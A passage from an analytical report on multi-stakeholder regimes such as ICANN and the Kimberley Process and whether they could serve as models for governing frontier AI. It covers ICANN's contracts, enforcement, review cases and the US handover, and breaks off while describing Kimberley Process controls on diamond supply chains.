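# Multi-stakeholder regimes such as ICANN and the Kimberley Process as models for AI governance

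## Sharing rule-making between states, firms and civil society

A multi-stakeholder regime is a standing arrangement in which firms, civil society groups and usually states share in making or running rules that cross borders. One example is ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), a non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's system of names. Another is the Kimberley Process, a certificate scheme against the trade in conflict diamonds, in which diamond companies and campaign groups take part alongside governments. Such regimes spread from the late 1990s, and Scholte (2020), in *Multistakeholderism*, puts their number in the scores, on subjects as varied as logging, vaccines and private security companies. The usual explanation is that governments could not agree on enough global rules to meet demand. Scholars and company heads have since asked whether such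 regimes would suit artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers build.

### How the form differs from its neighbours

*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) sets three conditions for a multistakeholder arrangement. It must involve at least two of four classes of actor: states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society. The participants must be dealing with something they regard as a public matter. And rules of procedure must divide authority among them, which the paper calls polyarchy. Their shares may be equal, as with voters who each cast one ballot, or differ in kind, as with the branches of a government. Combining the four classes with the two ways of sharing authority gives 22 possible forms. The definition is broad enough to include a partnership between states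 and an intergovernmental organisation, without firms or civil society. Scholte comes closer to ordinary usage, describing most global multistakeholder initiatives as bringing together business, civil society and government, with a few leaving government out.

A treaty body is not a multi-stakeholder regime, because only states hold seats in it. Nor is a trade association, even one with hundreds of members, because all of them are firms. A body that consults outsiders is easier to mistake for one, because states, firms and civil society may all take part, but it qualifies only if the outsiders have some authority. Raymond and DeNardis exclude arrangements in which one party commands and the rest obey, because those who obey have no real part in governing. Scholte draws a similar line between "ancillary" arrangements, such as the United Nations hearing from business and campaigners before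 its member states decide, and "executive" ones, in which the mixed body itself makes and administers the rules. Some cases fall between the two.

In AI diplomacy so far, governments have almost always consulted other stakeholders rather than shared rule-making with them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows a series of processes from agenda to final text and finds governments in control at each step. More than 2,000 delegates, including company staff and academics, attended the first international summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint declaration before they arrived. Campaign groups, experts and firms contributed to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but states then negotiated the most sensitive stage behind closed doors at the request of the United States,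 which did not want governments' positions made public. Natorski studied processes that governments had convened, so his sample was unlikely to include a regime founded by firms or campaigners. His cases do show that stakeholders' presence is weak evidence that they share in making the rules.

Milton Mueller, who has written a history of ICANN, argued in a keynote speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024) that any organisation can now claim the multi-stakeholder label by inviting a lot of people, and that the label obscures who decides and how. Malcolm (2015) made a milder version of this complaint in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, arguing that a yes-or-no label is too crude and that bodies that are not especially open have been able to adopt it.

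### What state custody can cover

Most people who propose a shared regime for AI want to avoid state custody, meaning control by governments, or an agency of governments, over frontier AI or the decisive choices about building and releasing it. State custody covers three kinds of control, and a government can have one without the others. It can hold the technology by owning the data centres, employing the researchers and possessing the weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). It can write the rules, for instance by deciding which tests a model must pass before release. It can also enforce the rules through inspections, fines or bans.

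In banking, the Basel III standards set how much capital banks must keep. Banks hold the money, an international committee writes the standard, and national regulators enforce it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes this division in recommending the same model for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices civilian nuclear energy, likewise inspects plants that it does not own. A state can also take partial custody. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the same period, OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners whom the government had approved. Both companies kept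 their models, but the government took over a large part of the decision about who could use them, which is a degree of state custody on the definition above.

A regime can leave the technology with firms, share rule-writing among several parties, and leave enforcement to states. Many need at least state enforcement. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) observed that self-governing associations have little power over their members unless the members comply willingly or the association can call on the state's laws and courts. He described the second situation as governing "in the shadow of the state". The shadow is a state backstop, meaning law or government power that applies when members ignore a shared scheme or the scheme fails.

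### Why the idea appeals to people who think about AI

Much of the appeal of sharing rule-making with firms is that they have the technical knowledge. Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant or examine an aircraft, but outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train frontier models. SiliconANGLE's report identifies this as the main obstacle to verifying any agreed rule. A rule-maker with no access to the models will also struggle to write sensible tests for them. Firms that help to write a test have to explain what they know, and they have less excuse for calling the test unworkable. Scholte reports that supporters of multi-stakeholder regimes in general also argue that a mixture of engineers, officials, activists and funders solves problems better than any one group, and that businesses and foundations bring in more money than governments alone.

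Treaties are also slow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judges that binding conventions will be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term. It expects a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead, some of which would need technology companies and civil society groups as formal members alongside governments. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one for expecting a mixed body soon, because new institutions of any kind take time. Mueller, with ICANN in mind, calls founding one "an arduous, treacherous process" that is bound to set off struggles for power.

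Another concern is that governments would control a very powerful technology. Mueller counts state actors among the most prominent sources of censorship, cybercrime, disinformation and espionage, and regards the lack of a central authority as a protection. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related argument in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he argued that putting "personal superintelligence" in many people's hands would help to stop a few firms and states from controlling the future. But he worries about companies as well as states, and his remedy is to spread the technology itself, whereas a shared regime gives more parties a say only in writing the rules. Creating such a regime would not in itself change which companies have the models.

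### Altman's proposal of July 2024

The best-known suggestion that AI governance might borrow from ICANN came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In the *Washington Post* of 25 July 2024, he called for an American-led coalition to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, and listed four things to get right: security, infrastructure, trade policy and global governance. On governance, in the passages that Axios quoted, he recalled his earlier idea of something like the IAEA for AI and named ICANN as another potential model. He described ICANN as a body that the US government established in 1998 to standardise how people navigate the digital world.

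The IAEA is made up of governments and sends inspectors, while ICANN is a private corporation that writes contracts. They also address different kinds of problem. Raymond and DeNardis note that internet governance has mostly faced coordination problems, in which everyone gains from settling on one answer and nobody gains much by departing from it. For example, two conflicting lists of internet names would be useless to everyone. A limit on dangerous AI work is different, because each developer may be better off if the others obey and it does not. Altman's stated reason for citing ICANN, that it standardises navigation, concerns coordination. His article therefore made a weak case for ICANN as a model for safety rules, whatever ICANN's merits as a model for technical standards. The Decoder, a news site, remarked at the time that his suggestions as a whole appeared to favour American technology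 firms, OpenAI in particular.

In spring 2023, OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence". By July 2026, Altman was proposing a US-led forum, citing aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA as examples. Rival proposals favour an agency of states. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency as part of a United Nations response, with companies involved but not in charge.

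### The objections

Firms have no public mandate. Voters in a democracy can remove a government, but a company's directors answer to its owners, and nobody elected either group to decide how much risk other people should bear. Chesterman and Hall argue that governments should listen to frontier AI companies, but that the companies should not set the terms on which humanity is governed, and that voluntary commitments are no substitute for public authority. They also argue that scientists and engineers should supply the evidence but cannot be expected to settle alone who gains and who loses. A firm may know better than anyone what a model can do, which gives it a claim to take part in making the rules but no special claim to decide what level of danger is acceptable.

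The other objection is capture, which is control of a rule-making body by the interests it is meant to restrain. It can happen without bad faith, because rule-making on technical subjects is long and expensive, and Mueller concedes that most people lack the time, money and knowledge to follow every controversy. Companies can pay staff to attend every meeting, hold the data the meetings depend on, and often cover part of the cost. These resources make them useful members but also make capture likely. Capture can also happen less visibly, when companies limit what the body covers. After AI executives proposed a common standards body at the June 2026 summit of the G7 (a group of seven large democracies), the Brookings commentary called the offer "obviously self-serving" and warned that the companies would prefer to confine the body to technical questions. That would look like accountability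 without restraining their conduct in the market.

Gleckman's *Multistakeholderism* argues that multi-stakeholder governance is a new way for corporations to try to govern the world. It starts from the observation that large firms already decide much about the goods, wages and technologies on which billions of people depend. Scholte cites political economists who similarly see these regimes as places where business, states and civil society settle on rules light enough not to disturb global markets.

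These objections do not rule out the idea, partly because the alternatives share some of the faults. Governments can also be captured. Natorski notes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the main international work on AI, so a purely intergovernmental regime could also leave most of the world following rules made by others. The Brookings commentary itself recommends accepting the executives' offer if government and civil society join the process and the result is enforceable. The disagreement is largely over whether firms would ever accept those conditions in a form that harmed their interests.

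### Input and output legitimacy

Much of this argument concerns two different reasons for obeying a rule, both of which Scharpf found in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Rules have input legitimacy when people accept them because those affected had a fair part in making them, and output legitimacy when people accept them because they solve the problem they were made for. Critics who say that firms have no mandate are talking about input legitimacy. Supporters who say that only firms know enough to write workable rules are talking about output legitimacy, so the two sides can easily fail to address each other's arguments.

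Scharpf was writing about European democracies' shrinking control over their economies, but his account of the trade-off also applies to AI governance. Under a consensus rule, one or a few determined objectors can block a decision. This is excellent for input legitimacy, since nobody who agreed can complain of the result, but poor for output legitimacy, because the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution when interests conflict. Majority voting gets more done, but Scharpf argued that people accept being outvoted only when they trust the majority to care about them, which requires some sense of being one community. Rival AI developers, the governments of competing powers and the groups that campaign against both have little of that sense.

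Proposals for AI governance differ in how they weigh broad participation against speed. Chesterman and Hall value the UN's Global Dialogue on AI because every country has a seat, but they acknowledge that UN processes move slowly. A small group of leading developers and friendly governments might act within months, but it would be acting for several billion people who had no say.

### Four questions for any such regime

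Calling a regime "multi-stakeholder" explains little about how it shares rule-making, so it is more useful to ask the same questions about each regime: who writes the rules, what makes them binding, who can challenge a decision, and which powers states keep.

Control over the rules depends on who holds seats and votes, what decision rule applies, and who drafts the text put to a vote. A group that may comment but not vote has only a consultative role, whatever its title.

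Rules can be binding because a state enforces them, a contract requires them, or buyers or governments insist on certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, firm or country meets a set standard. Often they are binding because of a chokepoint, something that everyone in a trade or network needs and a few parties control, which lets those parties make access conditional on following the rules. Mueller thinks AI regimes lack a chokepoint. The internet has a root zone, the single master list at the top of its naming system, which everyone wants to be consistent. He sees nothing comparable in AI that would bring its developers and users together, so he finds calls for "global governance" of AI laughable, whether they come from the UN or from companies and think tanks.

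A right to challenge decisions matters most to people without a vote. Challenges may go to an internal appeal, an independent panel or an ordinary court, and may be open only to members or to anyone the rule harms. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019) treats the quality of procedure as a ground for acceptance separate from input and output, and judges it by whether rule-makers are accountable and their work is open and inclusive. Regimes with weak input legitimacy need good procedure more than most.

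States can keep any of the three parts of custody, in any proportion. They may also keep the power to leave the regime, override it by law, or cut off its funding. Even if a government never uses these powers, they affect what other members are willing to propose.

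## ICANN and the internet's naming system

Mueller's objection that AI has no root zone depends on what the root zone does for ICANN. When someone types an address ending in .org, their computer passes it to a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks a root server where to find the servers for .org, then asks those servers where to find the site. Every root server holds a copy of the same short file, the root zone, which lists fewer than 1,500 endings ("top-level domains") and the servers responsible for each. If an ending is missing from the file, ordinary users cannot reach any name under it, however much equipment its owner has.

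Twelve organisations run the root servers, including NASA, the University of Maryland and Verisign, the American company that also runs .com. They copy the root zone file but have no say in its contents. ICANN oversees changes to the file through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers, which checks each request before Verisign edits and publishes the file.

No law obliges most resolvers to use this root. Rival roots have existed since the 1990s, and anyone can point a resolver at one. Few people do, because a name that works for only some users is not very useful. A registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names under an ending, would therefore lose nearly all its customers if ICANN removed its ending from the root. This lets ICANN press companies to sign contracts, since it can refuse a place in the root to any that will not. ICANN keeps this power only as long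 as internet providers go on using the same root file, and a large country could order its providers to switch. Russia passed a law in 2019 that provides for a national naming system.

### From a policy to a contract

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* make it responsible for coordinating the names in the root and policy on second-level names (the "example" in example.com) under generic endings, those that do not belong to a country. It has no public authority to fine or prosecute anyone, so it imposes its rules through a chain of contracts.

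ICANN signs a registry agreement with the company that runs each generic ending, such as .com or .shop. It also accredits registrars, the retailers such as GoDaddy that sell names to the public, and registries must sell through them. Each registrar must include certain terms in its agreement with every customer. A bakery in Osaka that registers a .com name therefore agrees that a trademark owner anywhere can take a complaint about the name to a private panel. The trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the bakery has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the bakery registered and used the name in bad faith. If the panel agrees, the registrar must cancel or transfer the name unless the bakery goes to court within ten business days. ICANN adopted this procedure in 1999, and panels have since decided tens of thousands of cases without a treaty.

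Registries and registrars also agree in their contracts to follow future "consensus policies" on a list of subjects, such as the stability of the system, disputes over names and the data that registrars collect about customers. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) writes these policies. Under ICANN's bylaws, it consists of four stakeholder groups in two houses. Registries and registrars form one house. The other contains commercial users, such as trademark owners, and non-commercial users, such as civil liberties groups.

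Annex A of ICANN's bylaws, which covers policymaking, requires a formal report on the issue, among other minimum steps. A working group then drafts recommendations, takes public comments and reports to the GNSO's council. To pass with full force, a recommendation needs two-thirds of the council members in each house, or three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other. ICANN's board can then reject it only by a vote of more than two-thirds. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in their house, so if they vote together, nobody can impose a consensus policy on them. This veto helps to explain why they agreed in advance to obey such policies. It also lets firms block the policies that would restrain them, which is close to the definition of capture, although the other house can likewise block policies the firms want.

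The policy on customers' data went through every stage of ICANN's process. Registrars used to have to publish the name, address and telephone number of anyone who registered a generic domain name. In May 2018, days before the European Union's data protection law took effect, ICANN's board suspended much of that duty with a temporary rule, which the contracts allow for a year at most. The GNSO set up a working group, and its council approved a permanent policy in March 2019 over the opposition of trademark owners and business users, who wanted easier access to the data. The board adopted most of it that May. The details were not settled until 2024, and registries and registrars had to comply with the final text only from August 2025. The policy applies equally to the groups that opposed it. But the process took seven years, and it started because states had passed a law that made the old contracts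 illegal to follow.

ICANN can avoid this route by negotiating contract changes directly with registries and registrars. Since April 2024 the amended contracts have required them to act on well-evidenced reports that someone is using a domain name for phishing or to spread malicious software. The negotiations took little more than a year. Users and campaigners could comment on the text but had no vote on it.

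### When a registry breaks a rule

If a company running a generic domain ending ignores reports of phishing, ICANN's compliance staff first contact it privately, with an inquiry and usually up to three notices. If the company does not respond properly, they send it a formal notice of breach and publish the notice on ICANN's website. The company then has 30 days to fix the problem.

If a registry fails to fix a breach, ICANN cannot end the contract immediately. Under the standard registry agreement, the two sides try mediation and then go to arbitration, and an arbitrator or a court must find that the registry has committed a "fundamental and material" breach. The registry then has ten days to comply with the finding. If it does not, ICANN may terminate the agreement and look for a new operator.

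Terminating a registry's contract should not take down the websites of customers who did nothing wrong, so registries deposit copies of their records with an independent agent, and ICANN keeps emergency operators on standby. An emergency operator can take over without waiting for an arbitrator if a registry's servers are down for longer than the contract allows. The first to do so was Nominet, the British registry, which took over the small ending .wed in December 2017.

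ICANN enforced the new duty on phishing in July 2024 by sending a notice of breach to the Chinese company that runs .top, an ending popular with fraudsters. The company was still running .top a year later. ICANN has rarely terminated its contract with a registry, and never with a large one. Verisign's would be the hardest to terminate, because .com has over 150 million names and its fees make up a large share of ICANN's income. Registrars have less protection, because if they don't cure a breach within 21 days, ICANN can end their accreditation on 15 days' notice without first winning an arbitration. It does this to several small registrars in a typical year.

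### Country codes

None of these arrangements apply to country-code domains such as .de, .uk and .cn. Their two-letter codes come from an international standard list that ICANN does not control. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who kept the internet's lists of names and numbers until 1998, appointed many of their operators before ICANN existed. Some operators have since exchanged letters with ICANN or signed short agreements about each side's responsibilities, and others have signed nothing. They choose how much to contribute to ICANN's budget, and its trademark procedure does not bind them. In Germany, trademark owners take disputes over .de names to court, while Nominet runs its own procedure for .uk. Country-code registries have a policy body at ICANN, but membership is voluntary and the body can make global rules on only a few subjects.

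Freenom, a Dutch company, ran the country-code endings of Tokelau and several African countries, gave most names away for free, and attracted a great deal of phishing. An affiliate was also an accredited registrar for generic endings until November 2023, when ICANN ended its accreditation for breach of contract. ICANN could not do the same for the free country-code names, which were the larger problem. Gabon and Mali took back their own endings, and Freenom left the business after Meta sued it in an American court.

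Country-code domains depend on the root as much as .com does, but ICANN has no contract with their operators. An operator has its place in the root because its country is on the list of country codes, so ICANN cannot make that place conditional on obedience. In theory ICANN can reassign a country code after serious misconduct, but in practice it first seeks agreement within the country.

### How the United States let go

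The American government paid for much of the early internet and held the contracts under which others ran its naming system. In 1997 the Clinton administration's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce rejected top-down regulation in favour of private contracts, and a policy paper of June 1998 called on the private sector to create a new non-profit body. ICANN was incorporated in California that September. According to Mueller's keynote for the Internet Governance Project, its founders described this as "privatization". The internet community adopted the term "multi-stakeholder" only between 2002 and 2005, when it needed a defence that would appeal to governments at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society.

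ICANN won its chokepoint with the US government's help, not by persuading firms that they would all benefit. Network Solutions, which then ran .com, at first refused to accept ICANN's authority. It signed a contract in November 1999, after the US Commerce Department, which had its own agreement with the company, negotiated terms with both sides. The early organisation was also unstable. In 2000 it let the public elect five directors online, but abandoned the idea within two years. In 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, called the whole experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. They did not, and Mueller estimates that the institution took 13 turbulent years to settle.

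The US government had planned to give up control by September 2000, but the Commerce Department kept approving every change to the root zone until 2016, which many other governments resented. Mueller traces the end of this arrangement to two events. At a treaty conference in 2012, the United States opposed giving governments more control over the internet while holding such control itself. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made that position harder to defend. In March 2014 the department announced that it would hand over its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Opponents in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, tried to stop the handover, and four state attorneys general sued to block it. A federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the department's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016.

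ICANN's board had adopted new bylaws for the handover on 27 May 2016, according to ICANN's *GNSO Bylaws Implementation Drafting Team*. The bylaws created an "Empowered Community" of five groups: the GNSO, the country-code registries, the bodies that give out internet addresses, a committee for ordinary users, and the governments' committee. ICANN (2016) listed removing directors, recalling the board and bringing independent reviews among the community's processes. The community can also reject budgets, and nobody can change the most important bylaws without its approval. Recalling the whole board requires four of the five groups to agree and no more than one to object.

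Giving power to the community meant deciding who spoke for it. One question in drafting the final report (ICANN, 2016) was whether the GNSO's council or its separate stakeholder groups should cast the GNSO's vote, since the council's job was to manage policy-making and some of these powers had nothing to do with policy. By 2025 the community had never recalled a board. Directors may behave better because they know it could, but the evidence cannot show whether they do.

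### What governments still hold

More than 180 governments belong to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee. Their officials cannot sit as voting directors, and Mueller calls their position "uniquely non-supreme" because states do not advise a private corporation anywhere else in international affairs. If the committee agrees on advice without a formal objection from any member, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it and must then look for a solution acceptable to both sides. A single government can therefore remove this protection by objecting. The governments also take part in the Empowered Community, except when it is challenging a board decision based on their advice.

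The United States has kept more influence than any other country because ICANN remains a California corporation. The state's attorney general supervises it as a charity, and people usually sue it in American courts. US sanctions also apply to it, so it may need a Treasury licence before it can sign a contract with a company in a sanctioned country. Between 2014 and 2016, families with court judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea over terrorism tried to seize those countries' domains, such as Iran's .ir, from ICANN. The decision fell to American courts, which refused. The appeal court reasoned partly that a seizure would harm third parties, including the people who used the names. The Commerce Department also still has an agreement with Verisign that limits the price of .com names.

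Other governments put pressure on the firms at the lower end of the chain of contracts. Mueller objects to the European Union's cybersecurity rules for registries and registrars, and to a US law on reporting cyber incidents that at first would have covered parts of ICANN's operations. ICANN asked for an exemption, and he thought the American authorities had received the request favourably. A state can later withdraw such an exemption.

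### The review cases

Anyone materially harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an independent review, in which a panel of arbitrators decides whether ICANN broke its own bylaws or articles of incorporation. The panel's rulings are binding under the 2016 bylaws, but it does not normally decide who should get a domain ending. Sophia Bekele, who brought one of the early cases, argues in the CircleID article *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that even the winners of these reviews receive no meaningful remedy. She counts more than a dozen cases since ICANN invited applications for new endings in 2012, and says a case costs millions of dollars in legal fees.

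In Bekele's own case, her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, competed for the .africa ending with a South African registry that had the African Union's support. In April 2013 the governments' committee advised against DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board stopped it. The review panel ruled for DotConnectAfrica in July 2015, and Bekele is right that it found a breach of the bylaws. The panel concluded that the committee had not acted fairly or openly towards the applicant, and that the board should have looked into this before following the advice. It told ICANN to resume the evaluation and to pay the costs of the review.

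Her article omits what happened next. ICANN resumed the evaluation, but the application failed because an ending named after a region needed support from at least 60% of that region's governments, and DotConnectAfrica could not show it had that support. The South African registry received .africa in 2017.

Bekele also complains, accurately, that evidence of staff misconduct never reached a trial. All applicants in 2012 had to waive their right to sue ICANN. DotConnectAfrica told the review panel that the waiver left it with no other forum, which helped it obtain a fuller hearing there. It then sued in California, arguing that the waiver was invalid. The trial court ruled in 2019 that DotConnectAfrica could not rely on both positions, and an appeal court agreed in 2021. The allegations of misconduct therefore remain unproven. Bekele's criticism still has force, because a system that requires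 applicants to give up their right to sue should offer a very good substitute for the courts.

Amazon, the retailer, did gain something by winning the .amazon case. Brazil and Peru objected to its application for the name. The United States at first blocked consensus in the governments' committee but relented in July 2013, and the board rejected the application in 2014. In July 2017 a review panel ruled, by two votes to one, that the board had deferred to the governments without judging for itself whether they had a good public policy reason. ICANN encouraged the company and the countries of the Amazon region to negotiate, but they failed to agree. In 2019 the board let the application go ahead despite Brazil's protests, and .amazon entered the root in 2020. Bekele describes the dispute as settled "only after political intervention", but that intervention mostly delayed a decision that went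 against the governments.

Her account of .persiangulf does not match the published ruling. She describes a case that a panel dismissed in January 2026, after years of review, because the claimant was a Bahraini company that had been dissolved since 2018. But the claimant over .persiangulf was the Gulf Cooperation Council, an organisation of Gulf states, which won against ICANN in 2016. Her description fits a different case, in which a Bahraini company called GCCIX sought the domain ending .gcc.

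A company named Dot Registry wanted to run the domain endings .inc, .llc and .llp. In 2016 a divided panel ruled that ICANN's board had not properly examined the company's complaints. The ruling did not give Dot Registry the endings, and others now run .inc and .llc. Namecheap, a registrar, challenged ICANN's decision to drop price limits for .org and other endings. In 2022 a panel found that ICANN had breached its duties of openness, but the panel did not restore the limits.

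Bekele's broader point still holds despite these corrections. Panels mostly rule on procedure and return the decision to the board that made it, as courts often do when they review a government department. But few small organisations could pay for such a case, and years after the 2016 bylaws promised a permanent panel of trained reviewers, it still did not exist.

### The .org sale and the Russian domains

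In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet, agreed to sell the registry for .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and campaign groups hold many of the roughly ten million .org names, and they feared higher prices and pressure to censor. Earlier that year ICANN had lifted the price limit on .org despite thousands of public comments against the change. A former chief executive of ICANN was advising Ethos.

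The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The board asked questions about the sale for months. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who had legal power over ICANN, wrote to urge the board to refuse, and two weeks later it did. The board objected to replacing a non-profit owner with one that answered to investors, and to the $360 million of debt that the sale would place on the registry. Public comment alone had not saved the price limit in 2019. This time the critics also had the attorney general's support and won, although nobody outside the board can know how much the letter mattered.

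ICANN refused to use the root against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. On 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domain endings and to shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied within days that ICANN had to stay neutral, that it had no power to impose sanctions, and that global policy did not allow it to disconnect a country's ending at one government's request. Cutting off .ru would also have hurt Russians looking for independent news and shown every other government that its own ending depended on ICANN's opinion of its conduct. Namecheap, a domain registrar that answers only to its owners and the law, stopped serving most Russian customers the same week.

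ICANN used its control over a contract to stop a sale within the naming system, but declined to use its control over the root to punish Russia. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate the content that domain names lead to. If it had agreed to cut Russia off, it would have found it hard to refuse the next request.

### Recent tests

The UN General Assembly finished a 20-year review of the information society summit on 17 December 2025. ICANN (2025) reports that the outcome reaffirmed the need for a multi-stakeholder approach to governing the internet. It also supported a permanent mandate for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that holds discussions but does not negotiate rules. ICANN was understandably pleased, because no government took over any of its functions. Several governments had wanted a separate track for officials within the forum. DENIC's *Developments in the internet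 governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) explains that opponents feared such a track would eventually turn the forum into an intergovernmental organisation, and that an expert group proposed a looser "Government Dialogue" instead.

Some governments would rather handle internet resources at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency, where only states vote. The ITU already has a resolution on its role in managing domain names and addresses (ITU 2026). Before the ITU's four-yearly conference in Doha in November 2026, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that governments might use such resolutions to expand the ITU's authority. China submitted a proposal on governments' role in managing domain names in non-Latin scripts, but the public register did not show whether China wanted to enlarge that role,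 according to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*.

The conference ended on 27 November, and 158 of the 179 states that attended signed its final texts. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the closing announcement did not explain how delegates had settled the proposals on internet governance, and that only authorised users could read the provisional texts. By contrast, anyone can read the GNSO's draft policies and the comments on them. The priorities listed in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) include AI standards, undersea cables and radio frequencies for the moon, but not domain names or addresses. This suggests no dramatic transfer of power took place, though small changes to a resolution can matter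 later.

ICANN's next test is a new round of applications for domain endings, its first since 2012. It scheduled the application period for 30 April to 12 August 2026, with a fee of $227,000 for each ending. In the last round, some rival applicants held private auctions in which the losers divided the winner's payment, so a company could profit by applying and losing. ICANN has banned such deals this time. Governments can again object to names, so disputes like those over .africa and .amazon are likely to return.

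A more serious failure occurred at AFRINIC, the registry in Mauritius that gives out internet addresses (the numbers that identify devices) to networks in Africa. It is one of five regional registries, which ICANN recognises but does not run. In 2020 and 2021 AFRINIC tried to take back about six million addresses from a member company, Cloud Innovation, which it accused of breaking the terms on which it held them. The company responded with a long series of lawsuits. Mauritian courts froze AFRINIC's bank accounts, its board lost so many directors that it could not make decisions, and in 2023 a court put it into receivership. Its receiver annulled a board election in June 2025 over disputed proxy votes, and members elected a new board that September. ICANN wrote letters and threatened to review AFRINIC's status, but the 2001 criteria for recognising a regional registry contained no procedure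 for removing one. ICANN and the other registries have since been drafting such a procedure.

### Does a narrow remit explain the record?

The usual explanation for ICANN's survival is that it does one small job that everyone wants done. A single root benefits all users, including governments that dislike each other, and a body that only keeps it consistent threatens few people. Mueller makes a version of this argument and adds that a wider scope would probably ruin ICANN's ability to do its existing work. Bekele, despite her grievances, agrees that ICANN was right to stay out of content. She compares it to an address book, which should not tell anyone what to write in a letter.

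The refusal over Russia is good evidence for this view, as is the contrast with content moderation, where Mueller sees no prospect of a single central agency. But much of what ICANN does is not coordination in Raymond and DeNardis's sense. Everyone gains from having only one .amazon, but the company and the countries of the region each wanted to control it. Interests also conflict over access to customers' data, the price of .org and the duty to remove phishing sites. Somebody loses in these disputes, and the shared interest in one root explains only why the losers stay, since a registry that dislikes a policy has no competing internet to move .shop to.

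AFRINIC shows that a narrow remit is not enough to protect a registry. Like ICANN, it had a small technical job, and every network benefits when no two use the same address. But IPv4 addresses, the older type, had become scarce, and a block of six million was worth well over $100 million. This gave one company a strong reason to fight the registry, and a national court had the power to freeze it. An American court could do the same to ICANN, which has had either better luck or better protection.

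ICANN inherited control of the root, the naming system's chokepoint, from the US government, rather than gaining it through cooperation. The government also helped get the largest registry to comply and backed the arrangement for 18 years. ICANN's narrow remit made it easier for Washington to give up its role and for others to tolerate the result.

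## The Kimberley Process and conflict diamonds

The Kimberley Process had no central point of control like the root zone that ICANN manages, because people mine diamonds in more than twenty countries, and along many African rivers a digger needs only a shovel and a sieve. In the 1990s rebel armies used such diggings to pay for wars. The campaign group Global Witness estimated in 1998 that UNITA, the rebel movement in Angola, had earned $3.7 billion from diamonds in six years. In Sierra Leone the Revolutionary United Front, notorious for cutting off civilians' hands, held the eastern diamond fields and traded stones for weapons through Liberia. Diamonds also helped pay for the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to estimates in a 2002 report by the Norwegian research institute Fafo, more than 2.3 million people had died there of hunger and disease since 1998, and another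 330,000 in the fighting.

The UN Security Council first tried embargoes on single countries. According to Binzel, Fehr and Link's *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (2024), it banned trade in Angolan diamonds that the government had not certified in 1998, and imposed a similar ban on Sierra Leone in 2000. Rebels moved their stones through neighbouring countries that issued no certificates. Partnership Africa Canada, a Canadian non-profit, found evidence of such smuggling in Belgian trade records. In the mid-1990s importers declared about six million carats a year as Liberian, although Liberia could mine perhaps 150,000. An effective scheme would have to include nearly every country that mined, traded or cut diamonds.

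Diamond companies and southern African governments had their own reasons to want a certification scheme. Botswana earned most of its export income from diamonds unconnected to any war, and a consumer boycott would have hurt it as much as it would the rebels. In May 2000 South Africa, Botswana and Namibia called a meeting in Kimberley, the South African mining town. Governments, campaigners and traders kept meeting for two and a half years, and the industry founded the World Diamond Council to represent it. The UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 2000. Governments adopted the scheme at Interlaken, in Switzerland, in November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003.

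The Kimberley Process's core document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments, as described in Security Council resolutions. This definition fits UNITA and the Revolutionary United Front exactly. It does not cover diamonds from mines where government soldiers shoot miners, diamonds from pits controlled by criminal gangs, or diamonds whose revenue a state uses to pay for an invasion. The participating governments were promising to protect one another from rebels, which is probably why so many agreed so quickly.

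### One parcel, from the river to the customs office

A digger in eastern Sierra Leone might sell diamonds to a licensed dealer, who sells them to an exporter in Freetown. Under the core document, each government should keep conflict diamonds out of this chain through "internal controls", backed by laws, penalties and official records of production and trade. Governments choose their own methods, and more specific measures, such as sending all cash purchases through banks, are only recommended.

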